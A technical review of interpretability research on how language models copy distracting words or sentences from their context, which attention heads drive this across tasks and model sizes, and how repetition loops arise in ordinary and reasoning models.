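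*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* describes a search with a better stopping rule. Its loss flattens out once the model prefers its ordinary answer to the sentence in the context, so removing further heads brings little reward. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions on prompts without context. With separate sets of heads for each kind of fact, average entrainment across six models fell from 2.02 to 0.05, close to zero. (This measure is the gain in average log-probability per token when the model repeats the whole context sentence, so the numbers aren't comparable with the logits above.)

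### Effects on other abilities

If the 36 heads for capitals were needed for ordinary recall, removing them should make the model worse at other questions. Niu and colleagues tested it on all 15 kinds of fact, without distractors, before and after removing the heads. On average, the right answer ranked first for 56 per cent of questions before and 55 per cent after. But accuracy changed a lot on some kinds of fact, rising from 37 to 60 per cent on languages and falling from 72 to 54.5 per cent on the countries of landmarks.

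The researchers consider these figures unreliable because some questions, such as the colour of an apple, have several valid answers. They prefer to count an answer as correct if it ranks in the top three. This objection is weaker for landmarks, which usually have only one country. The top-three figures are also questionable because, for the altered model, they are identical to the top-ten figures on all 15 kinds of fact, which is unlikely unless the table contains a mistake.

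The other tests showed smaller effects. Accuracy on two-digit addition, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 95.8 to 97.9 per cent. Top-three accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 3 points on spelling correction, as in "sakne" to "snake", and English-to-French word translation, with one, two or five examples. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 56.3 to 55.5 per cent.

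These results show that the model can still learn a simple task from examples without the 36 heads. They are weaker evidence about useful copying, because the right answer in these tasks is usually a word that hasn't appeared in the prompt. A better test would require the model to give a name or number that it can only find in a passage.

### From a boosted word to a wrong answer

In the capitals test, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 even with the distractor present, so the ablation had almost no wrong answers to correct. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, six models answered freely, and a true but irrelevant sentence lowered their average accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 per cent. Switching off the heads for each kind of fact nearly eliminated entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on prompts without context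 by 6.8 points, so damage to ordinary recall may have hidden some of the benefit.

Another likely reason is that many of the errors weren't copies. The base version of Gemma-2-9B saw its score fall from 61.5 to 7.8 per cent, while the instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 84.8 to 75.6. Given a sentence and a question, a base model may write more text of the same sort instead of answering. The scoring would count that as an error even if the output didn't contain the distractor.

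*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant text in maths problems affects both the steps a model chooses and the accuracy of its arithmetic, so here too distraction involves more than repeating a word.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, estimated how much of the harm comes from the mere presence of a number by comparing misleading clauses with neutral ones that contain the same number. In an invented example about a baker, the misleading clause is "she baked 4 loaves last week" and the neutral one is "she lives at number 4". They also tested a version of the neutral clause without a number. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the models reasoned step by step.

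| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, with the number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Misleading, with the number | 78.0 | 55.6 |

The Llama model lost about 1 point from the extra text, about another 4 from the number, and about another 12 from the misleading meaning. A general boost to tokens that appear in the prompt could explain the loss from the number, but most of the total loss depends on what the clause appears to mean.

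Qu and Gomes traced the failures to the layers where the model works out which operations to perform. In those layers, they found 163 heads that attend to the misleading clause and make the model more likely to use it. Switching those heads off also damaged performance on ordinary problems, cutting accuracy to 6 per cent on ones the model had solved before. Doubling the output of 134 other heads, which make the model less likely to use the clause, led it to solve 51 per cent of the problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 19 per cent for doubling a similar number of random heads from other layers.

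## Whether distraction heads are shared across tasks, and what model size changes

Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads separately in 15 relations (kinds of fact) and found a different set for each. They concluded that the heads are specific to each relation. If they are right, stopping a model from repeating distractors will require finding a separate set of heads for every relation. Two studies from 2026 instead found heads that work across many relations. The effect of model size is also disputed, because larger models boost some distractors less and others more.

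### Using one relation's heads on another

The results of Niu and colleagues already suggested some sharing of heads across tasks. They switched off the 36 heads for capital cities while the model answered other kinds of question. The table compares this with switching off each relation's own heads. The last three columns give the right answer's lead over the distractor, in logits.

| Kind of fact | Heads in its own set | All heads on | Own heads off | Capitals heads off |
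|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 33 | 8.68 | 13.35 | 13.27 |
| Landmark's continent | 52 | 2.51 | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 56 | 0.97 | 11.16 | 4.59 |
| Product's maker | 110 | 3.62 | 16.47 | 7.42 |
| Tool for a task | 66 | 4.70 | 12.31 | 6.53 |

The lead grew in all 14 of the other relations. On average, the borrowed heads produced about half the gain that a relation's own heads did. The share ranged from 24 per cent for tools to 98 per cent for largest cities, which are often also capitals. The comparison slightly disadvantages the borrowed heads, because most relations' own sets contained more heads.

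Finding different heads for each relation is weak evidence, since repeated searches on capitals alone also returned different heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports similar instability in ACDC, an automatic method for finding the parts of a network that perform a task. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer substantially changed the results. Several heads can do the same job, so two searches may select different heads and still find the same process. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticises earlier research for not testing this possibility.

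A better test is to try the parts found for one task on another, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does. Its largest set of parts worked moderately well on several other tasks, but probably because the set was so large.

### Nineteen relations and 80 heads

In October 2026, Zheng and Shi published a transfer test that keeps the number of heads fixed. They used 19 relations in four families: associations (France and Paris), attributes (banana and yellow), parts and wholes (wheel and car), and categories (sparrow and bird). Every distractor was a true statement about something other than the subject of the question. For each relation, they used a search to rank the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, then set the outputs of the top 80 to zero.

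Their main measure is recovery, the logits gained by the removal divided by the logits lost to the distractor. Dividing by the loss makes relations comparable, since the average loss is 4.8 logits for parts and wholes but only 2.7 for attributes.

| Source of the 80 heads | Average gain in logits | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A relation from a different family | 2.80 | 0.84 |
| Another relation from the same family | 3.16 | 0.96 |
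| The same relation | 4.72 | 1.40 |

Heads found on one relation undid most of the damage in unrelated ones. If the heads served only one relation, the top row would be near zero, as it was for 80 random heads (−0.09). Heads found on the same relation still did considerably better, so the search also picks up something specific to the relation. The results followed the same order in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

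The advantage of the same family over a different one is much less certain, at only 0.12 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.236. Relations within a family also tend to share their wording. "The sparrow is a kind of bird" and "The rose is a kind of flower" have the same structure, so heads that respond to the structure would transfer between them regardless of family. Wording clearly affects these heads, because recovery for category relations dropped from 1.72 to 0.97 when Zheng and Shi found heads with one sentence template and tested them on another.

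### Shared heads and their substitutes

The researchers then ran the search on a mixture of all the relations to get a single shared set. They compared it with several other sets of 80 heads.

| Set of 80 heads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Shared, from a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Specific to the relation | 1.40 |
| From a mixture of one family's relations | 1.31 |
| From one family, with the shared heads excluded | 0.96 |
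| Rarely found by the relation-specific searches | 0.08 |

One set of heads shared across all relations worked about as well as 19 relation-specific sets. The shared set did better on attributes and categories, while the relation-specific sets did slightly better on the other two families.

The shared set had 33 heads in common with the average relation-specific set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also note that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one relation-specific set. This adds little evidence of sharing, because with 19 sets of 80 heads, about 63 of the 80 shared heads would appear in at least one by chance.

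They describe the shared heads as a core that each relation supplements with heads of its own. To test this, they removed the shared heads, the family's extra heads and the relation's extra heads in every combination and fitted a simple sum to the results:

gain in logits = −0.25 + 2.94 (shared) + 1.01 (family) + 1.16 (relation)

The formula counts each group's term only when the researchers remove that group of heads. The shared heads contribute most, and adding interactions between groups barely improves the fit. The formula explains only 57 per cent of the variation in the gains, so it summarises them roughly and does not describe how the network combines the heads.

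Removing the replacement set, which contains none of the shared heads, still restores nearly everything lost to the distractor, and this complicates the idea of a core. Zheng and Shi emphasise that recovery fell from 1.31 to 0.96 when the shared heads were excluded, but for category relations it rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00. The shared heads are a useful place to intervene in many relations, but removing other heads can counter the distractor almost as well.

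### Recovery above 1

A recovery of 1.46 seems to mean that removing the heads more than reversed the distractor's effect, but part of the excess over 1 comes from averaging ratios. Suppose removing some heads gains 2 logits on each of two prompts, where the distractor had caused losses of 0.5 and 4. The recoveries are 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25, even though the total gain of 4 is less than the total loss of 4.5. In the real data, removing the shared heads gained 4.90 logits on average, and the distractors had caused an average loss of 3.86. Dividing the average gain by the average loss gives 1.27.

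Most of the remaining excess seems to come from an effect unrelated to the distractor. Zheng and Shi report a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the shared heads, meaning that removing them raised the right answer's lead by about a logit on prompts with no distractor. Subtracting that 0.99 from 4.90 leaves 3.91, almost exactly the amount by which the distractors had lowered the lead. This calculation is rough because the averages may weight the prompts differently, but it suggests that the heads pass on nearly all of the distractor's effect and also slightly support rival answers even when those answers don't appear in the prompt.

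A recovery above 1 is therefore good evidence that removing the heads changes the answer, but not that the heads copy. Removing heads that weaken the right answer on every prompt would also give a high recovery.

Zheng and Shi also ran a less disruptive test that comes closer to isolating the distractor's effect. They recorded the heads' outputs on a clean prompt and inserted them at the answer position of the distracting prompt, which left the heads' ordinary contribution in place. In 100 test cases, inserting the shared heads' outputs recovered 60 per cent of the loss, compared with 6.5 per cent for rarely found heads. The other 40 per cent may come from other parts of the network, or from the same heads at earlier positions, which this test didn't change.

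### Clean prompts and useful context

Removing the shared heads has a clearer advantage over removing relation-specific ones when there is no distractor. On eight kinds of fact from another dataset, the intact model ranked the right answer in its top three 82.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 84.1 per cent without the shared heads and fell to an average of 78.5 per cent without a relation-specific set. Removing the heads for capital cities cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 85.6 to 41.7 per cent. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also selects heads needed for recalling facts, whereas a search on a mix of relations favours heads whose removal helps on all of them. Accuracy within the top ten hardly changed, so most of the right answers that dropped out of the top three stayed in the top ten.

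Their evidence on whether removing the shared heads harms the model's use of helpful context is weaker. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation from examples stayed at 100 per cent, but the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was in the top ten, which is too easy a test to reveal much damage. They also used harder tasks with invented mappings, where the model has to take the answer from the prompt. On 272 such items, the right answer came first 31.6 per cent of the time with or without the shared heads, but removing them reduced how often it was in the top ten from 66.9 to 61.0 per cent. The largest loss was on mappings to made-up labels, where the model should copy from the prompt.

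### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu had reached a similar conclusion about shared heads in June 2026, in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. Across 26 models, they measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when the prompt already contains the sentence. In one example, the prompt was "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", and they calculated how likely the model was to answer with the first sentence. The score averaged 2.02 in six of the models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, meaning that each token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as likely on average (e^2.02 ≈ 7.5).

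The researchers searched these six models for heads in each of 16 relations. They called a head shared if at least 8 of the 16 searches selected it, and 2 to 4 per cent of all heads met this threshold. Switching off the shared heads roughly halved the score, so each token became only about 3 times as likely. Switching off the relation-specific heads removed nearly all of the effect. This might mean that half of the effect depends on the particular relation, but the researchers let the number of heads vary, so the sets aren't as comparable as those of Zheng and Shi.

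The shared heads again did less harm to other answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Heads switched off | No context | Irrelevant sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Relation-specific | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | 75.2 | 64.5 |

Removing the shared heads recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentence. Models also varied widely around the averages. The base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points without any context, while the instruction-tuned models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

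Like the results of Zheng and Shi, the sentence score probably includes a lot of literal copying. To score the word "France", the researchers supply "Paris is part of", which also appears in the prompt, so an induction head can match it. Induction heads would work across relations because literal copying doesn't depend on what the words mean. If many of the shared heads are induction heads, both studies may have found a general copying mechanism but revealed little about the boost to a lone random word. Scoring the shared heads for prefix matching would test whether they are induction heads.

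### Entrainment in larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the boost to a single distracting word in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They used the same four kinds of context as Niu and colleagues, with one important change to the counterfactual kind. Each example below comes before "The capital of Germany is".

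| Context | Example | Boost at 111M | Boost at 13B | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random | Telescope. | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

The boosts are in logits. The exponents come from fitting a power law to the seven models:

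boost = a × N^b

Here N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope b, which ordinary regression can fit. A negative b means the boost shrinks as models grow. With ten times as many parameters, the fitted boost from counterfactual context falls by slightly more than half, and the fitted boost from a random word rises by about 65 per cent.

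With N in billions, the seven counterfactual values give the power law a constant of about 4.83. It then predicts a boost of 4.83 × 13^(−0.33) ≈ 2.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model, reasonably close to the measured 2.30. For the 2.7-billion model it predicts 3.48, well above the measured 2.46. The counterfactual boost hardly fell between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the random boost hardly rose between 6.7 and 13 billion. The power law describes the overall trend, but seven models are too few to justify extending it to much larger ones. Six models from another family, Pythia, showed the same trends with somewhat smaller exponents.

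Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring arbitrary words. The second conclusion is misleading if it suggests that larger models give more wrong answers. Without context, the right answer's lead over the random word was 6.27 logits in the smallest model and 10.42 in the largest. When the random word appeared in the prompt, the leads fell to 5.54 and 8.24. The lead fell more in the largest model but was still larger than in the smallest.

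The improvement on false claims is larger. After a counterfactual sentence, the false word scored 5.53 logits above the right answer in the smallest model and 1.03 below it in the largest. All the models in between still favoured the false word. However, about a third of the fall in the boost that the sentence gives the false word comes from a higher starting point. Larger models gave that word a higher logit even without context, perhaps because they have learned that Munich is a German city.

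The researchers propose that larger models get better both at copying patterns and at filtering out text that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that the filter works only on meaningful context. This doesn't fit the results for the irrelevant sentences, which are meaningful and true but gave a larger boost in larger models. A distinction between relevant and irrelevant context fits them better.

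### Comparing the size trends

Liu and Chu also found that entrainment falls as models get larger when the text is ordinary sentences. They compared 20 models from four families, including Qwen2.5-72B. In the Qwen3 family, the score for repeating an opinion from the prompt fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Entrainment for related sentences also fell with size in Cerebras-GPT. Liu and Chu tested only meaningful sentences, so their results don't contradict the rise for random words.

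An opinion in the prompt also raised the probability of other opinions that neither appeared there nor answered the question. This effect grew with model size, from roughly 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Larger models may repeat the exact sentence less readily but pick up more of its topic or style.

The two studies do disagree about false statements. Liu and Chu found that when the question was which country Tokyo is in, entrainment from sentences such as "Tokyo is part of France" rose slightly with model size. The false sentence contradicts the fact in question in both studies, so that can't explain the disagreement. The difference in measures might explain it, because only "France" makes the sentence false and the average also includes the harmless words before it. The models also differ in age and training.

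Neither study tests whether model size changes the stronger effect of false statements that Niu and colleagues reported. Their false sentences concern a different subject from the question, so a model can't reject the distractor just by recalling the right answer, as it can with "The capital of Germany is Munich". That prompt also repeats the question's wording exactly, which gives an induction head a perfect match.

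Cerebras-GPT and Pythia both date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Training may matter as much as size. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, a random word gained 4.01 logits in Llama-3.1-8B, about twice as much as in the larger Cerebras-GPT model.

Tests on whole tasks don't show a consistent trend with model size either. Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, which had nearly equal average scores on clean prompts. An irrelevant document lowered the smaller model's score by 23 per cent and the larger one's by 15 per cent. When the distractor resembled the question, the scores fell by 44 and 41 per cent. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports the opposite trend for stray instructions inside reference text. With thinking mode off, the average pass rate of Qwen3 models fell from 66 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 38 per cent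 at 235 billion. A model that is better at following instructions could be more prone to obeying stray ones, which is a different failure from repeating a word.

It is still unclear how the heads change with model size. Kukreja and colleagues measured only outputs, and both searches for shared heads used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Running the same search on small and large models from one family would show whether, as models grow, the copying heads get stronger or other parts of the network get better at countering them.

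## Repetition loops and the heads that sustain them

As a model generates text, its output becomes part of its input, so words it has just generated can become more probable in the same way as a distractor in the prompt. Sometimes the result is a repetition loop, where the model generates the same sequence of tokens over and over. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, probably start loops when the prompt already repeats itself. Many other loops seem to begin for different reasons, and copying then helps to keep them going.

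Whether a loop lasts also depends on how the program picks each token. Most programs draw tokens at random and use a setting called temperature to control how random the draw is:

probability of a token ∝ exp(logit / temperature)

When one token leads another by one logit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises its odds over the other from about 2.7:1 to about 148:1. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

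### How a loop feeds itself

Suppose a model has written "Let me check the total again" and has begun to repeat it, reaching "Let me check". An induction head raises the logit of "the", which followed "check" the first time. If the model completes the sentence, the context contains two copies, and the head can attend to both during the next repetition.

The table uses invented numbers for a ten-token sentence to show how quickly this can escalate. Before any copy exists, each token of the sentence has log odds of −1 relative to all other tokens combined. Each copy in the context adds 1.5 to these log odds.

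| Copies in the context | Log odds of each token | Probability of each token | Probability of another full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 97% | 74% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 99.8% | 99% |

At a temperature of 1, the model will almost certainly stop repeating the sentence after one copy, but it is unlikely to stop after five. With greedy decoding, the model repeats the sentence indefinitely after a single copy, because each token of the sentence is already more likely than all the alternatives together.

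A real head would add less with each new match, because its attention weights sum to 1. If each match gets 50 times as much weight as each of 100 other positions, one match receives a third of the attention, two together receive half, and three together receive 60 per cent. Heads also differ in how they use several matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase repeated seven times. Some induction heads attended to the latest copy, while others spread their attention over all the copies. Only the heads that spread their attention gain much from each extra copy.

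Measurements of real loops show the same growth in confidence. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that the longer a repetition goes on, the more confident a model becomes of continuing it. They call this a catalyst because it strengthens a loop whatever started it. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations at the same token in successive cycles in *Circular Reasoning*. As the loop went on, the activations became nearly identical and the model's uncertainty about the next token fell towards zero.

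GPT-2's predictions closely match human guesses the first time a passage appears, but diverge from them when the passage repeats. Some of this difference comes from certain attention heads in a middle layer, and making those heads favour recent text brings the model closer to human behaviour.

This feedback can also help. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) relates few-shot learning to repetition loops because in both, a pattern in the text makes its own continuation more likely. Repetition makes a consistent answer format in the demonstrations easier for the model to follow, but it does the same for an accidental pattern that leads to a wrong answer.

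More repetition doesn't always make further repetition more likely. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word. They trace this failure to attention sinks, in which heads give the first token of a text a very large share of their attention. Long runs of a single word disrupt the circuit that produces the sink. Loops of whole sentences don't necessarily disrupt it, so a model could get stuck repeating sentences and still fail to repeat a single word.

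### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Pythia models, an open family trained on a large text collection called The Pile, can reach a loop in at least two ways. The model may start repeating itself while continuing a passage of ordinary text, or the prompt may already contain a repeated sequence. Pythia-1.4B ended up in a loop after 82.5 per cent of the ordinary passages and after every repeating prompt. The loops look alike, typically with cycles of about 25 tokens, but the model behaves differently in the lead-up to them.

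| | Loop from ordinary text | Loop from a repeating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | High from the early cycles | Low at first, then much higher around the second cycle |
| Active attention heads | Many, spread across the network | A few |
| Development in training | Appears early, with no definite circuit | Relies on heads that specialise gradually |
| Effect of more random sampling | The model keeps repeating, but the repeated text changes | The model mostly keeps repeating the same text |

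The last row describes prompts that already contain several cycles. The sampling method was top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

The right-hand column fits induction heads, which have nothing to copy until the sequence has occurred once and need time in training to form. The left-hand column doesn't fit them well, because loops from ordinary text involve too many heads too early, and the model attends heavily to tokens that carry little information. One explanation is that the model falls back on repetition when it can't find anything relevant in the context. The attention pattern alone is weak evidence for this, since attention sinks also draw heavy attention to uninformative tokens in normal text.

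The two kinds of loop become more alike as they continue. Confidence becomes high in both, and in loops from ordinary text the heads' activity falls or levels off. This would fit with copying gradually taking over a loop that something else had started. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the comparison, the same two heads dominated in both kinds of loop and became much more active at the second cycle, so the two kinds may barely differ in very small models.

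In loops from repeating prompts, some heads counteracted the repetition, and did so more strongly as it continued, which doesn't fit a simple account of copying heads at work. The comparison also shows only which heads are active. Finding out which ones are necessary for the loop requires removing them.

### Removing induction heads

The boldest claim about induction heads comes from Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argue that induction heads drown out the other heads during a loop, and they measure this dominance with a ratio:

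toxicity = size of the induction heads' logits / (size of the induction heads' logits + size of the other heads' logits)

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply during a test that called for 512 repetitions and stayed fairly low on exam questions. The proposed remedy divides each induction head's output by ln(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. By the 512th token, the heads contribute less than a sixth of their normal output.

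Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined", and it has serious problems. Its proof that dominance makes the model certain assumes an initial distribution spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. With Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, that distribution would have an entropy of about 12 nats, but the paper's table gives starting values of about 5. According to the text, the damped model can follow instructions to repeat something up to 512 times, but a table lists a count of 118.9 for the same test.

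Even without these errors, the set-up could not show that induction heads cause unwanted loops. Copying heads would be expected to contribute a lot when the task is to copy. The ratio also measures only the size of a contribution, so a head that strongly suppressed the repeated token would raise it too.

Ablating the top six induction heads in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 made its output more repetitive, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' account suggests. A measure of how often tokens recur within a short window, usually 20 tokens, rose by 0.31 on average. Removing other heads changed it by −0.02. For the prompt "The capital of India is", the intact model's first word was "home", and the altered model's was "India", repeated from the prompt. The effect was largest with three to five heads removed and shrank with more. The 355-million-parameter version showed a smaller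 effect in the same direction.

Restoring the original activations in the ablated model reversed 96.5 per cent of the change. This adds little evidence, because putting back what the ablation removed should largely reverse its effect. The contrast with other heads is better evidence. The measure is crude because it counts any token that recurs within the window, including common words, so a text can score high without entering a loop.

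Repetition may have increased because the model lost the specific information that induction heads bring in from the context, and so fell back on common words and repeated them more often. Removing the heads may also have disrupted copy suppression, which normally lowers the logits of repeated tokens. Whatever the reason, GPT-2 can evidently repeat itself without its strongest induction heads. The result is weaker evidence about whether those heads keep an established loop going, because they were already missing when the text began.

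### Repetition neurons and features

Some of the search for what sustains repetition has moved from attention heads to individual neurons in MLP layers. Hiraoka and Inui identified "repetition neurons", which become active when a model repeats itself. Their activity resembles that of circuits for in-context learning, so it is unclear whether removing these neurons would also damage in-context learning.

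*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the effect of ablating repetition neurons depends on their layer. Ablating those in the middle layers reduced repetition and left in-context learning largely intact. Neurons in layers near the output were more important for in-context learning, apparently because they help turn a detected pattern into a prediction. Ablating the neurons and the induction heads together removed nearly all of the model's ability to recognise a repeated pattern.

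The joint result suggests that neurons and heads both contribute to the same ability. Heads can fetch a token from an earlier copy, and neurons can then strengthen the prediction. But induction heads are best at handling repeated patterns already in the prompt, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the same neurons and heads start a loop in the middle of ordinary text.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found features linked to repetition, and deactivating them reduced repetition, so the features play some causal role. This work doesn't identify which heads or neurons produce the features, so it can't show how a loop starts.

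### Repetition in the training data

A model might also loop because its training text is repetitive. The strongest evidence is that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and that hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training reduced the repetition.

This explanation doesn't compete directly with one based on copying heads, because data could affect loops by shaping the heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, linked the formation of induction heads to how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training text. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, excluded repeated sequences from the training loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict them, and verbatim repetition fell by 66 per cent. Training can therefore encourage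 or discourage copying, although a model that copies less may still fall into loops that begin in some other way.

In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, asked whether models trained on the same text also repeat in the same way. The census covers 17 models and uses a very simple procedure:

1. Give the model two random tokens and nothing else.
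2. Take its most probable next token.
3. Drop the oldest token, so that the model again sees only two, and repeat.

Some runs reach a token that the model then repeats endlessly, such as a line break. For each model, Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 runs ended this way and how many ended at the model's most common endpoint, whether or not the model stayed there. The table gives the counts for some of the models trained on The Pile.

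| Model | Type of network | Most common endpoint | Runs reaching it | Runs ending in a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | line break | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia-1B | Transformer | line break | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | "side" | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Transformer | line break | 59% | 4% |
| RWKV-4-169M | Recurrent | line break | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | State space | "The" | 57% | 0% |

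Pythia-1B and GPT-Neo-2.7B are both transformers trained on the same collection, and both often arrive at a line break, but only Pythia tends to get stuck repeating it. The training text may help determine which token a model tends towards, but it can't by itself determine whether the model gets stuck on that token. The families also differ in their training schedules and other choices, so the census can't identify why only Pythia tends to get stuck.

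Training Pythia-410M on a version of The Pile with near-duplicates removed barely changed the share of self-repeating runs, which fell from 46 to 43 per cent. This isn't a clean test of the data explanation, because the smaller dataset ran out before training ended and the model was trained on much of it a second time.

The census also tested a specific version of the data explanation, in which models drift towards words that many other words tend to lead to. The models instead drifted towards common tokens, whatever usually comes before them. In 12 of 13 models, the usual endpoint ranked in the top tenth of tokens by how many others tend to lead to it, but such tokens are also very common. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint scored above its peers in only one model.

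The census helps clarify the role of copying heads mainly because its models take only two tokens as context. When those tokens differ, an induction head has no earlier match, so it can't explain how a run moves from one token to the next. It could help only at the end, when both tokens are the same and the second matches the first. Yet every run would loop if it continued long enough, because a fixed rule applied to a finite number of token pairs must return to a pair it has already visited. Loops of several different tokens would then arise even though an induction head had nothing to copy.

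This is far from normal use. Self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of the six models Vera Zúñiga tested when the models could see their last 16 tokens. A nine-token prefix was also enough to change a model's behavior. The census shows that a short memory and greedy decoding can produce loops without copying heads, but it doesn't show that most real loops begin this way.

### Loops in recent reasoning models

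Loops became less common as developers improved their models and training data, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues measured looping on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. They counted a response as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

All the open reasoning models tested looped at low temperatures. At temperatures near zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Raising the temperature removed most loops.

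Duan and colleagues built a harder test, LoopBench, from tasks that tend to cause loops. Its 700 items include square roots to many digits, long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Duan and colleagues separate statement loops, where sentences repeat, from numerical loops, where digits repeat. The table gives the percentage of items that led to each.

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
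|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9 | 17.1 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 1.7 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 18.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

These rates come from tasks chosen to provoke loops. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 didn't loop, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped on 6.7 per cent of problems. Pipis and colleagues found a rate of 37 per cent for the same DeepSeek model, but they used different settings and a different definition of a loop, and they also included the 2024 exam, so neither figure is the model's true rate. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers have since released much stronger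 ones.

The rates of numerical loops may be too high if the scoring doesn't allow for long divisions whose correct answer is an endlessly repeating decimal. Statement loops are more clearly a fault and more specific to reasoning models. Qwen3-8B produced about six times as many statement loops as its base version, although the two had similar rates of numerical loops.

Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating statement loops from numerical loops resolves part of the conflict. As the Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell from 10.4 to 5.4 to 4.3 per cent, while numerical loops rose from 18.9 to 22.0 to 26.4 per cent. Statement loops also fell with size in the DeepSeek models based on Qwen. These trends are hard to see in the totals because the changes partly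 cancel.

### How a chain of reasoning gets stuck

Some models loop far more often than their teachers, which suggests that loops come from imperfect learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on responses written by QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30 per cent of its responses and the teacher in 4 per cent. A perfect copy would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the student must have learned something slightly wrong.

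They show how this could happen with a simple result about probabilities. At some step, the teacher repeats an earlier fact with probability p and takes a useful new step with probability 1 − p. There are n possible new steps, each equally often the right one, and the student can't tell which is right in the present case. Its best strategy in training is to divide the probability between them:

probability of repeating = p

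probability of each new step = (1 − p) / n

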